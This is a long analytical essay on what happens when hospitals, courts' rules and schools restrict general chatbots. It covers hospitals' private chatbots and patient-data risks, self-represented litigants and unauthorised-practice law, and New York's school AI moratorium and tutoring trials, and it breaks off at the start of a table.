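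Providence, an American system of 52 hospitals, decided against banning ChatGPT because it expected staff to keep using it unmonitored on their personal computers (Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Providence created its own ChatGPT*). It gave its 120,000 staff a private chatbot instead. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston also built one, but prohibited its use in direct clinical care. An oncologist there could use it to draft a research summary but not to ask about a patient's treatment. Some of the Swedish physicians consulted ChatGPT about that kind of question.

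No hospital appears to have published a measure of shadow use from before and after it introduced an approved chatbot. The closest evidence is how many staff adopted an approved one. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 14 months of a private chatbot at Boston Children's Hospital. Of about 15,800 employees, 2,149 asked for access and 1,134 used it at least once. Even if all 1,134 had been using ChatGPT and stopped, the approved chatbot would have ended shadow use for only about 7% of staff.

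The approved chatbot was also worse than ChatGPT because it had no internet search, received new models months late and limited each person's monthly use. Staff had to request access. But in a small survey of people who had signed up and then used it little or not at all, only 6% wanted more or different features, while about half had not found time to try it and 22% could not work out how to use it. Some respondents wrote that they had another AI platform, but Rader and colleagues had no data on staff use of public chatbots.

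At the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, 322 of 1,484 intended users registered for the hospital's chatbot (Grünig 2026, *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*). It runs on the hospital's own server, which keeps patient data on site but limits the choice of model. Most of the 91 users who completed a survey were satisfied, but 34 criticised the quality of its answers, and 12 of those mentioned false answers, including invented references. The survey did not cover whether they also used ChatGPT.

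Even a strong approved chatbot may not replace the specialised tools that doctors prefer. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that gave as many as 35 Mayo Clinic clinicians a business version of ChatGPT in January and February 2026. In the first survey, 11 of 20 respondents used it for clinical reasoning. By the end, 5 of 17 did, and several still preferred evidence-linked tools such as OpenEvidence for higher-stakes questions. The samples are very small, and the researchers interpret the change as a move towards lower-risk tasks, but some riskier questions may have gone to tools outside the pilot.

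Jessica Lamb, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Healthcare Brew that shadow use had become "much less of a problem" because most organisations now have an approved language model and clearer rules. She may be right about large hospitals, but she gave no figures, and many health systems are McKinsey's clients.

A hospital could test this by introducing its chatbot one department at a time. Before and after each rollout, it would count connections from that department's computers to public chatbots and anonymously survey staff about using them on their phones. Logs of the approved tool alone are not enough, because they don't record use of other chatbots. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* covers 30,503 conversations on a chatbot at Stanford's children's hospital, but most physicians there had access to a different approved chatbot through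 the university. The hospital's logs therefore miss much of the physicians' approved use and all of their shadow use.

### A discharge summary in a consumer account

When doctors use ChatGPT instead of an approved hospital chatbot, the main extra risk is often to patients' data, because the two may run on similar models and give similar answers. For example, a doctor might delete the name and hospital number from a discharge summary, paste the rest into a personal ChatGPT account and ask for a simple translation for a patient who reads only Portuguese.

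The text still shows that a 67-year-old woman left a named hospital on 9 March after treatment for liver disease, and that she drinks heavily. If the hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, half of them women, about 27 women leave on an average day. If their ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there is about a 70% chance that she was the only 67-year-old woman to leave that day. A neighbour who saw her come home could then recognise her in the text and learn about the drinking. According to an article in Insurance Journal, republished from The Conversation, clinical details, dates and places can identify people even without their names.

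The summary is now on a company's servers, possibly in another country, under terms the doctor accepted as a private customer. It may stay in the account's history long after the patient has gone home, and the company may use it to improve its models if the doctor's account settings allow that. The hospital has no record of this and can't tell the patient, delete the text or remove the doctor's access when they change jobs.

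At Boston Children's, the doctor could have pasted in the same summary without removing the name. The hospital's contract with Microsoft covers patient data, Microsoft does not keep the conversations, and the hospital stores its own encrypted record of who asked what. The translation could still contain mistakes, but if something went wrong, the hospital could find out which patients were affected.

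Most pastes into consumer accounts probably cause no harm. The Insurance Journal article notes that publicly documented leaks from shadow use in healthcare are rare, though hospitals that don't record this use would seldom discover one. The most likely leak is probably an ordinary one, such as someone guessing the doctor's password.

An unapproved AI note-taker leaked patient information at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, according to *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026). It joined an online meeting of liver specialists through the personal calendar of a physician who had left the hospital 15 months earlier but was still on the invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The hospital could have prevented the leak by removing the physician from the invitation,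 but not by blocking ChatGPT on its network.

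## People who go to court without a lawyer

Unlike a doctor, a tenant or debtor who consults ChatGPT before a hearing usually lacks the training to notice its mistakes, and may face an opponent whose lawyer will spot them. The obvious reason to ask a chatbot is that a lawyer costs too much, but rules on unauthorised practice also stop people who are not lawyers from offering cheaper help. Some people could therefore be using chatbots in place of that help.

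### Legal information and legal advice

American states let anyone publish legal information but reserve legal advice for lawyers. A leaflet may explain that a creditor can sue too late, but telling a particular woman that her creditor did so, and that she should tick the box on the court form that says so, is legal advice. New York's highest court has held that practising law includes "the rendering of legal advice and opinions directed to particular clients", as the federal appeals court for New York recounts in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2d Cir. 2025). New York imposes both civil and criminal penalties for practising law without a licence.

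A general chatbot can give both legal information and legal advice. If a user asks how time limits on debt work, the reply is information, but if she pastes in her court papers and asks which defence applies to her, the reply is advice in any ordinary sense. It is unsettled whether such a reply is also unauthorised practice of law by the chatbot's maker. A company that built a chatbot only to advise debtors would be in a weaker legal position, because individual advice would be the chatbot's whole purpose.

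### Upsolve's challenge in New York

Upsolve, a nonprofit, wants to train volunteers to help New Yorkers whom creditors have sued. Debt collection accounts for about a quarter of all suits in the state's courts, and in 70% to 90% of them the defendant never appears and loses by default, according to the Second Circuit. Many of the claims are meritless, but a creditor who wins by default doesn't have to prove anything and can take money from the defendant's wages or bank account.

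New York offers defendants a one-page form with tick boxes, but some of them refer to "laches" or a failure to "mitigate damages". Upsolve's volunteers would ask a defendant simple questions, then advise whether to answer the suit, which boxes to tick and where to file the form. Parishioners often ask one prospective volunteer, the Reverend John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, for this help, but he has to refer them to agencies with long waiting lists. A chatbot built to give the same advice would probably face the same obstacle as the volunteers.

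Upsolve sued in 2022, arguing that the rules violate its right to free speech, and a federal judge let the programme go ahead while the case continued. In September 2025 the Second Circuit overturned that order. It agreed that the rules restrict speech but held that the restriction does not depend on the content of the speech, which makes the rules easier to defend. The state must show that they serve an important interest and do not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

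In March 2026 another judge, Lewis Kaplan, applied that test and dismissed the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Kaplan held that it did not matter whether Upsolve's own volunteers would give good advice, because the test concerns everyone who might advise people in the middle of a lawsuit, including the incompetent and the dishonest. He added that volunteers could qualify for an exemption with two semesters of law school and supervision by a lawyer-run programme, which is a demanding requirement for someone like a pastor who wants to help with a one-page form.

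According to Shapiro's *Amicus Brief*, a notice from the Manhattan Institute, the Supreme Court declined to review the earlier decision and the case is now back at the Second Circuit. The institute, a conservative think tank that supports Upsolve, objects that Kaplan ruled without any evidence on whether the advice harms anyone. The Cato Institute adds in *Upsolve v. James* that established lawyers historically promoted such rules to limit competition. Advocates for poor consumers were divided, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*.

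Kaplan may be right about the constitutional test, but answering the safety question does require that evidence. In the first section's harm formula, the people who do nothing are those who lose by default, and their harm rate is very high. A volunteer would have to give very bad advice to leave many of them worse off. The risk is greater for defendants who would otherwise have reached a legal aid lawyer in time.

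Under Kaplan's ruling, Upsolve may still post its training guide online, including its advice on when to raise each defence. A defendant could then paste the guide and her court papers into ChatGPT and ask which boxes to tick. She would be relying on an unsupervised chatbot instead of the trained volunteer New York had barred from advising her.

### Supervised services and DoNotPay

Other states have relaxed their rules. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court started a supervised pilot program that lets approved companies offer legal services in ways the ordinary rules forbid, sometimes through software or staff who are not lawyers. Arizona ended its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms in 2021, and it licenses paraprofessionals to advise clients in some areas, including family law.

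Utah's regulators compare the number of harm complaints with the number of services that participants provide, and their early reports recorded very few complaints for tens of thousands of services. This is more informative than a list of scandals because it shows how common complaints are. But complaints understate harm, since a client who missed a good defence because of bad advice may never find out. Neither state appears to have measured whether these services draw people away from general chatbots.

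DoNotPay, an American company, sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer. An order that became final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that the service performed as well as a lawyer.

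The order restricted a claim and left the product on sale, as did Pennsylvania's action against characters posing as psychiatrists, so the case is a poor example of regulators blocking useful legal help.

### What court filings show

The best evidence on what people without lawyers do with chatbots comes from the federal courts. Each year from 2005 to 2022, between 9.5% and 12.1% of civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, had at least one self-represented party. That share reached 16.8% in the year to September 2025, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026). The three work for micro1, which produces tests of legal AI, but their court figures come from public records.

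Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. This controls for anything that affected a whole district, such as a higher filing fee or a backlog. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the non-prisoner cases than in the prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after allowing for an earlier upward trend.

The rise was largest where a litigant has to write a complaint from scratch:

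| Type of case | Self-represented plaintiffs, 2010–2022 average | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26% | 38% |
| Other cases under federal statutes | 11% | 21% |
| Real property | 20% | 25% |
| Social security appeals | 6.4% | 4.0% |

Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and the form is one page long. One would expect this if chatbots had made drafting easier, since a one-page form needs little drafting.

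Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt was rising, and people who can't pay a credit card bill can't afford a lawyer. In 2025 federal agencies also dropped many consumer and civil rights cases, which may have left people to sue on their own. The comparison with prisoners does not rule out either explanation, because prisoners' petitions mostly concern other matters.

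Fee-waiver data are evidence against financial hardship as the main cause of the rise in self-representation. A plaintiff who can't afford the $405 federal filing fee can ask the court to waive it. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that average quarterly filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 4,152 before ChatGPT's launch to 6,423 after it, while the share with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. By a rough calculation, people who paid the fee account for about three-quarters of the increase. Many of them still couldn't have afforded a lawyer, who would cost far more than $405. The federal cuts remain a plausible cause of part of the 2025 jump, but self-representation was already rising in 2024.

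Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Half of the sample dated from before ChatGPT, and the detector flagged only one of those 800 complaints. This weakens Georgetown Law's objection that such detectors often flag human writing and that nobody had tested this one on legal text. The more likely error is that the detector misses AI text that a litigant has edited, which would make 18% too low.

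Cohen-Sasson used a cruder measure based on even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that AI tends to use. The share of freely written complaints flagged by this measure rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's launch. Among finished cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged ones cited more law. In cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 3 of 47 and the others won 28 of 333, but three wins are too few for a useful comparison.

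These dismissals do not show that chatbots ruined good cases. A chatbot can make a weak claim look sound, and may have encouraged filings by people who would otherwise have given up, often for good reason. The study also includes only finished cases, which overrepresents hopeless ones because they finish soonest. Even before general chatbots were available, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

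Some of the burden falls on judges and opponents, who have to deal with each motion. Shah and Levy found that activity per court in the first 180 days of self-represented cases had grown by 158% by mid-2025. The harm formula leaves this burden out because it counts only harm to users.

### Invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, usually citations to cases that do not exist. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the database's file on 12 October, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People without lawyers were responsible for 885 of the American entries, or 59%, and 587 involved lawyers.

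These figures include only errors that were caught, and nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with AI. If judges caught 500 invented citations in a year, that would be 5% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings but only 0.1% of 500,000. A case also enters the database only if a court discussed the AI use and found or implied that the material was invented. Whether an error is caught depends partly on the opponent, since a good lawyer will check every citation but two neighbours suing each other may check none. The 59% therefore can't show whether people without lawyers make more of these mistakes than lawyers do.

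Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), called it a scandal that free AI tools had "betrayed" so many people without lawyers. That criticism is fair for the people in the database. But nobody keeps an equivalent list of people who won with a chatbot's help, as Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* points out, so the public mostly sees evidence of failures.

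The quarterly number of cases has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and had logged 117 in the fourth when Robert wrote. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better AI, and if AI-assisted filings kept increasing, the error rate must have fallen faster than the count. In Britain, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

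The remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Every case in such a brief is real, so a judge has no obvious reason to check further, and a person who lost without a lawyer would probably never learn why.

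### Whether specialised legal AI is more accurate

Blocking a purpose-built legal tool does more harm if the tool is much more accurate than ChatGPT, as such tools seemed to be in 2025. Varun Magesh and colleagues found that research products sold to lawyers, which look up real documents before answering, gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time, depending on the product (cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). GPT-4, working without a legal database, did so 43% of the time.

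The gap between ChatGPT and specialised legal research products then narrowed. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared ChatGPT with three of these products and found their overall scores close, although the legal products relied on more authoritative sources. By then ChatGPT could search the web, which gave it some of the advantage the legal products had offered.

The 2026 tests mostly measure professional work. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model, met an average of 83% of the marking criteria across 24 areas of law on a test made by Harvey, a legal AI company. In a separate run in October, the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. These results are compatible because a model that meets each of eight independent criteria 83% of the time will meet all eight only about 23% of the time. For a litigant, a single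 mistake, such as missing the filing deadline, can still lose the case.

Courts have also caught errors from specialised legal products. According to Vaquill, about 57 of the 117 American lawyer entries in Charlotin's database that name a tool mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. These counts can't show which is safer, because more lawyers may use ChatGPT than any single legal product.

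None of these tests compares the options a person without a lawyer would have, such as ChatGPT and a tool built for tenants facing eviction. A narrow tool could be much more reliable because its makers can check every form and deadline in advance. General chatbots can gain some of this reliability too. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, lets users connect several popular AI assistants to its database of real court decisions for free. The connection helps a chatbot find real cases, but Hicks warns that someone still has to read them to see whether they support the argument.

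### Who is liable, and who can read the chats

The main test of whether a general chatbot can practise law without a licence is Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's suit against OpenAI. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024 and later raised concerns about the settlement with her lawyer, according to *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026). Nippon alleges that ChatGPT then helped her try to undo the settlement. ChatGPT helped her file 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements, and then a new lawsuit, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

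Nippon Life's complaint (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence under Illinois law and of interfering with the settlement contract. The insurer wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The judge had not ruled by June, according to JetStream, a security company, and no later decision appears to have been reported.

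Dela Torre already had a lawyer, so she didn't turn to ChatGPT because she lacked one or because a tool was blocked. If Nippon's account is true, it suffered a real loss, because it had to answer each motion. But if Nippon wins, OpenAI would have a strong reason to make ChatGPT refuse legal questions from everyone, including the New Yorkers whom Upsolve's volunteers may not advise. Courts already have a narrower remedy, because they can punish people who abuse them with repeated filings.

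Attorney-client privilege protects confidential conversations with a lawyer, and the work-product rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit, but people who use a chatbot instead of a lawyer may have neither protection. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, ruled that neither applied to the exchanges that Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant, had with Claude (Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*). Prosecutors could therefore read them. According to AI Law Wiki, one reason was that Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use Claude.

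Lawfare criticizes parts of Rakoff's reasoning but considers the result probably right. If Heppner had discussed the case with a well-informed friend who wasn't a lawyer, that conversation wouldn't have been privileged either.

People without lawyers may get more protection for their use of AI. AI Law Wiki reports that in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI materials as work product because AI is a "tool, not a person". The difference from Rakoff's ruling makes some sense, since people without lawyers have to prepare their own cases, and his approach would leave nearly all of that preparation open to the other side. Both are trial court rulings, so other judges don't have to follow either one. As of December 2026, a tenant who tells ChatGPT that she missed two rent payments can't be sure her landlord won't see the admission.

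### Blocked tools and the price of lawyers

Zhang and colleagues set out a simple model of why people represent themselves. Someone with a claim worth v can hire a lawyer, go alone or give up. A lawyer costs c and wins with probability L. Going alone costs d in time and effort and wins with the lower probability S. Going alone is the best choice when

d / S ≤ v ≤ (c − d) / (L − S)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer costs $8,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone spends $2,000 worth of effort and wins 20% of the time. Going alone is best for claims worth $10,000 to $15,000. If a chatbot halves the effort, that range widens to $5,000 to $17,500. People with claims below $10,000 would previously have given up, and those with claims above $15,000 would have hired a lawyer. If lawyers also cut their price to $4,000, the upper limit would drop to $7,500, and people with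 larger claims would hire one.

The evidence suggests that more of the new self-represented litigants would otherwise have given up than hired a lawyer. Real household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, and between 2022 and 2025 represented cases grew by 21% and self-represented ones by 86%. Cohen-Sasson also found no clear sign that people were replacing lawyers, although represented filings were about 3% lower on average after ChatGPT's launch than in the years before it.

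Social security appeals are the strongest evidence that access to lawyers matters. Representatives handle most of these claims, and the law caps their fees. People could use ChatGPT for these appeals as easily as for any others, yet self-representation fell. Most people seem to prefer a lawyer when they can get an affordable one.

Rules against unauthorised practice probably explain much less of the chatbot use. They long predate chatbots, and self-representation in federal courts barely changed before 2022. Few people had a purpose-built tool to lose, and DoNotPay's customers kept theirs. The locations of AI-flagged complaints give no clear sign of displacement either. The share of complaints flagged was highest, at 33%, in the group of federal courts that includes Utah, and lowest, at 15%, in the group that includes Arizona, although both states had relaxed their rules. This is a weak test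 because each group covers several states.

A better test would use state court records to compare Utah and Arizona with states that kept strict rules. Federal records would miss most of the effect, because the newly permitted services mainly handle matters such as divorce and debt, which state courts decide. Researchers would also need to ask defendants in debt and eviction cases what help they had looked for, whether they had used a chatbot, and whether they had answered the suit. Displacement is most likely among New York's debt defendants, because Upsolve had a service ready for them. Even in New York, most defendants who never respond to a suit may not be asking ChatGPT either.

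## School bans, approved tutors and students' own chatbots

A tenant who asks ChatGPT about an eviction only needs the right answer, but a student is supposed to work the answer out, so a chatbot can do harm even when it is correct. Some school systems have blocked general chatbots for this reason, and others have adopted AI tutors that give hints instead of answers. New York City has now restricted both general chatbots and AI tutors.

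### New York City's changes of course

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in January 2023, about five weeks after the chatbot launched. The department cited the risk to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the content, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Schools that planned to study the technology could ask for access. The chancellor, David Banks, announced a change of approach that May in an essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. He promised to support teachers and students as they explored the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023).

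Like Italy's order, the block applied to a general chatbot, not an approved tool, so it is little evidence about displacement. Government Technology reports that students and teachers have used AI more since the block ended, but AI use grew nearly everywhere in those years.

New York City's draft guidance in March 2026 still left open whether students could use AI for homework, or use personal chatbot accounts alongside approved tools (Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*). On 2 September, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that students use directly. It covers nearly 600,000 children, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade, when most students are 13 or 14 (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026)). Students with disabilities and those learning English can keep the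 tools they need.

Unlike the 2023 block, the moratorium affects software that schools had already adopted. The city is turning off the generative features of about 38 products and will drop any product whose maker can't separate those features from the rest, according to Klein (2026) in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*. The products include Amira Learning, a reading tool, and software from the publisher HMH. A seventh-grader who used an AI helper in class last year could now ask ChatGPT instead, which would be displaced use. On the same day, Los Angeles announced a moratorium on AI for all students on district-owned devices.

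New York's high schools may apply to use one of five approved tools, for at most 50,000 students in total. The moratorium covers two-thirds of the city's students, which leaves roughly 300,000 in high school, so at most about a sixth of them can take part. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* allows 15 minutes a week with Quill, a writing tool, and 20 minutes with Edia, a maths tool, which students may use only in class and not for homework.

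Approval in New York has so far meant that a tool passed a review of data privacy and security. The city has promised to examine bias and teaching quality too, and is planning a limited evaluation of the five pilots. Until it does, parents can infer little from a tool's approval about whether their children will learn more with it than with ChatGPT.

### What a school's filter can reach

A school can block ChatGPT on its own network by checking each requested address against a list and refusing connections to blocked sites. Filtering software on school-owned laptops can do the same at home. But a student's own phone can connect through a mobile network or the family's internet provider, bypassing the school's filter. Collecting phones in the morning can close this gap during the school day, but students can still use ChatGPT on their phones for homework.

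A teacher can also forbid chatbots for an essay written at home, but she can enforce the rule only if she recognises a chatbot's writing. Edia is for class only, so a student in the pilot who gets stuck on an equation in the evening has no approved tutor to ask. Most of the use that worries schools probably happens then, so neither the moratorium nor the pilots are likely to change it much.

It would be difficult to measure how much bans change students' chatbot use. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that city officials have admitted they have little hard data on how much AI students and staff use, and that they had not named the 38 products when they announced the moratorium. A survey that simply compared schools with and without bans could easily mislead, because heavy use may have prompted the ban, as it may have in British GP practices. Students at a school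 with a ban also have more reason to hide their use.

Comparing two groups of New York schools would avoid part of this problem. The moratorium now covers both groups, but students in the first used the disabled features last year, while students in the second never had them. If the use of ChatGPT for homework rose more in the first group, that would suggest students had switched to it from the disabled features. The software companies' records would show which schools belong in each group. The city's advisory panel is due to recommend future policy in April 2027. That leaves time for an anonymous survey, but it is too late to survey students before the moratorium.

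### New South Wales's own chatbot

The Australian state of New South Wales built a school chatbot called NSWEduChat. The education department began testing it in 16 schools in early 2024 and expanded the trial to 50 a term later (NSW Department of Education). Since 14 October 2025, every public school student from Year 5, when most are 10 or 11, has been able to use it. The state intends it as a secure alternative to free services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, according to iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October*.

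EducationHQ's *Tailored tech* reports that NSWEduChat asks guiding questions instead of giving full or direct answers, that students are expected to reason about their replies, and that students in the trial most often used it for feedback on their writing. It also filters content. The NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat Parental Privacy Notice* tells parents that the department records every question their child asks and every reply, along with the child's name or a unique identifier.

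These features give parents more protection, but they also give students more reason to use something else. A 15-year-old can turn to ChatGPT to get an answer by tomorrow morning, or to ask about something private without the school system keeping a record. The students most likely to misuse a general chatbot are therefore among the least likely to give it up for NSWEduChat.

The department has described engagement in the trial schools as high, but it does not appear to have published how many students use NSWEduChat now, what they learn from it, or whether they use ChatGPT less. The app can show students optional surveys, which could ask about other chatbots but would miss students who never open the app.

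An external review of EdChat, South Australia's school chatbot, covered more than 10,000 students and found that 94% of their interactions concerned school subjects, according to the state's Department for Education. This is reassuring about how students use EdChat, but students will tend to keep to schoolwork on a chatbot they know belongs to their school. The figure would also be the same whether or not they asked ChatGPT to write their essays at home.

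### A plain chatbot and a tutor built on the same model

The best-known evidence that a tutor can be safer than a plain chatbot comes from a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, which Bastani and colleagues describe in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered around 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students solved practice problems and then took an exam without help.

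During practice, every student had course notes and a textbook. One group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but included material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton). The rest had no AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that GPT Base users solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI but scored 17% lower on the exam. GPT Tutor users solved 127% more practice problems correctly but did no better on the exam than students without AI.

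Suppose a typical student without AI solved 10 practice problems and scored 50 on the exam. A GPT Base user would have solved about 15 and scored 41 or 42. A GPT Tutor user would have solved nearly 23 and still scored about 50. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have wrongly concluded that both chatbots were helping.

In the Turkish trial, the tutor's only advantage was that it did less harm than the plain chatbot. Banning the tutor would not have changed exam results if all its users had gone back to working alone. If two-fifths of them had moved to the plain chatbot instead and lost 17% each, their average result would have fallen by about 7%. Banning the plain chatbot would have helped, but only if the ban had also worked at home.

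That calculation depends on students using a 2023 model in a classroom experiment. Later trials of plain chatbots have been less alarming. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a University of Nottingham experiment in which 572 students learned some Esperanto. Those with unrestricted ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions but did about as well on an unaided exam as those who could only browse the web. A short written guide on using ChatGPT to learn made no clear difference. In another trial in the review, students with ChatGPT did considerably better on an unaided orthopaedics exam. General chatbots evidently don't always harm learning, but a 17% loss in an ordinary maths class is enough to worry a school.

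### Tutors that students use, and tutors they ignore

Newer AI tutors teach much better when students work with them. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and the AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a smaller trial that Google and the maths platform Eedi ran with 165 students in five British secondary schools. When human tutors checked and sent messages drafted by Google's teaching model, students solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% with human tutors alone. The tutored students in these trials were already in a tutoring conversation, whereas students in an ordinary school usually have to start one themselves.

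*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's learning team and the organisation Fab AI, covers 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. In half the classrooms, teachers had students use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher set the goal of the lesson, students worked in pairs with Gemini, and the class discussed what they had found. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages.

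Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google had an interest in the result, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons without Gemini, so the gain may come partly from working in pairs or having a device.

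The students in Sierra Leone used Gemini, a general chatbot that students elsewhere might use to avoid writing an essay, but they used it with one feature switched on and in lessons a teacher had planned. The feature and the planning seem to have mattered more than whether anyone had approved the product. Of the students, 69% completed the 12 hours the researchers had asked for, which few school programmes achieve.

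Students in Tennessee mostly ignored a more cautious tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo in 18 middle schools over two school years. Khanmigo, made by the nonprofit Khan Academy, asks students questions and won't give them answers. In each school they randomly chose one or two grades to use it with Khan Academy's exercises in daily sessions for students who had fallen behind in maths. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

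Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what would be expected from Khan Academy's exercises without the AI, based on earlier research. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, the AI tutor, but the typical student sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised and wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically in January 2026, but students' use did not detectably change.

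Khan Academy founder Sal Khan stresses a different figure from the same trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, an estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a student who took part for a full year. The estimate is reasonable for students who attend, but it covers the exercises and the tutor together. Khan had earlier called the tutor a "non-event" for most students, according to Chalkbeat, and the Tennessee records support that description.

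Low use is an old problem in educational software. Researchers call it the five-percent problem because, as a rule of thumb, only about 5% of students use a program as much as its makers recommend (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). A Stanford centre found that students used another AI tutor for an average of two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when schools expected an hour (LA School Report). Two minutes a week is little more than an hour over a school year, so even if all of it replaced time on ChatGPT, the difference would not be noticeable.

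The University of Maryland wanted to test its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave it to half of 30 instructors, whose classes had 2,379 students in all. Among sections of the same course, those with the assistant had final grades 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower and participation in online coursework 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with the assistant, but the evidence for this difference was weaker.

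Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students who were offered the assistant ever used it. If those students accounted for the whole 0.29 SD drop, each would have lost about 1.9 SD, enough to move an average student to around the 3rd percentile. That is hard to believe, since about 40% of users opened it only once. With just 30 instructors, some of the gap may come from differences in how they graded or ran their courses. The university's chatbot may also have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT, in which case the approved tool would have increased shadow use. To check this, researchers would need to know how much students in each group used their own chatbots.

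Although a university had approved and supplied the assistant, it worked more like GPT Base than GPT Tutor. By default it gave answers directly, and Bartanen notes that only two instructors had the guided setting on when the term ended. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of requests, and for comments on their own work in fewer than 1%.

| Trial | Tool | How much students used it | Result |
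|---|---|---|---|
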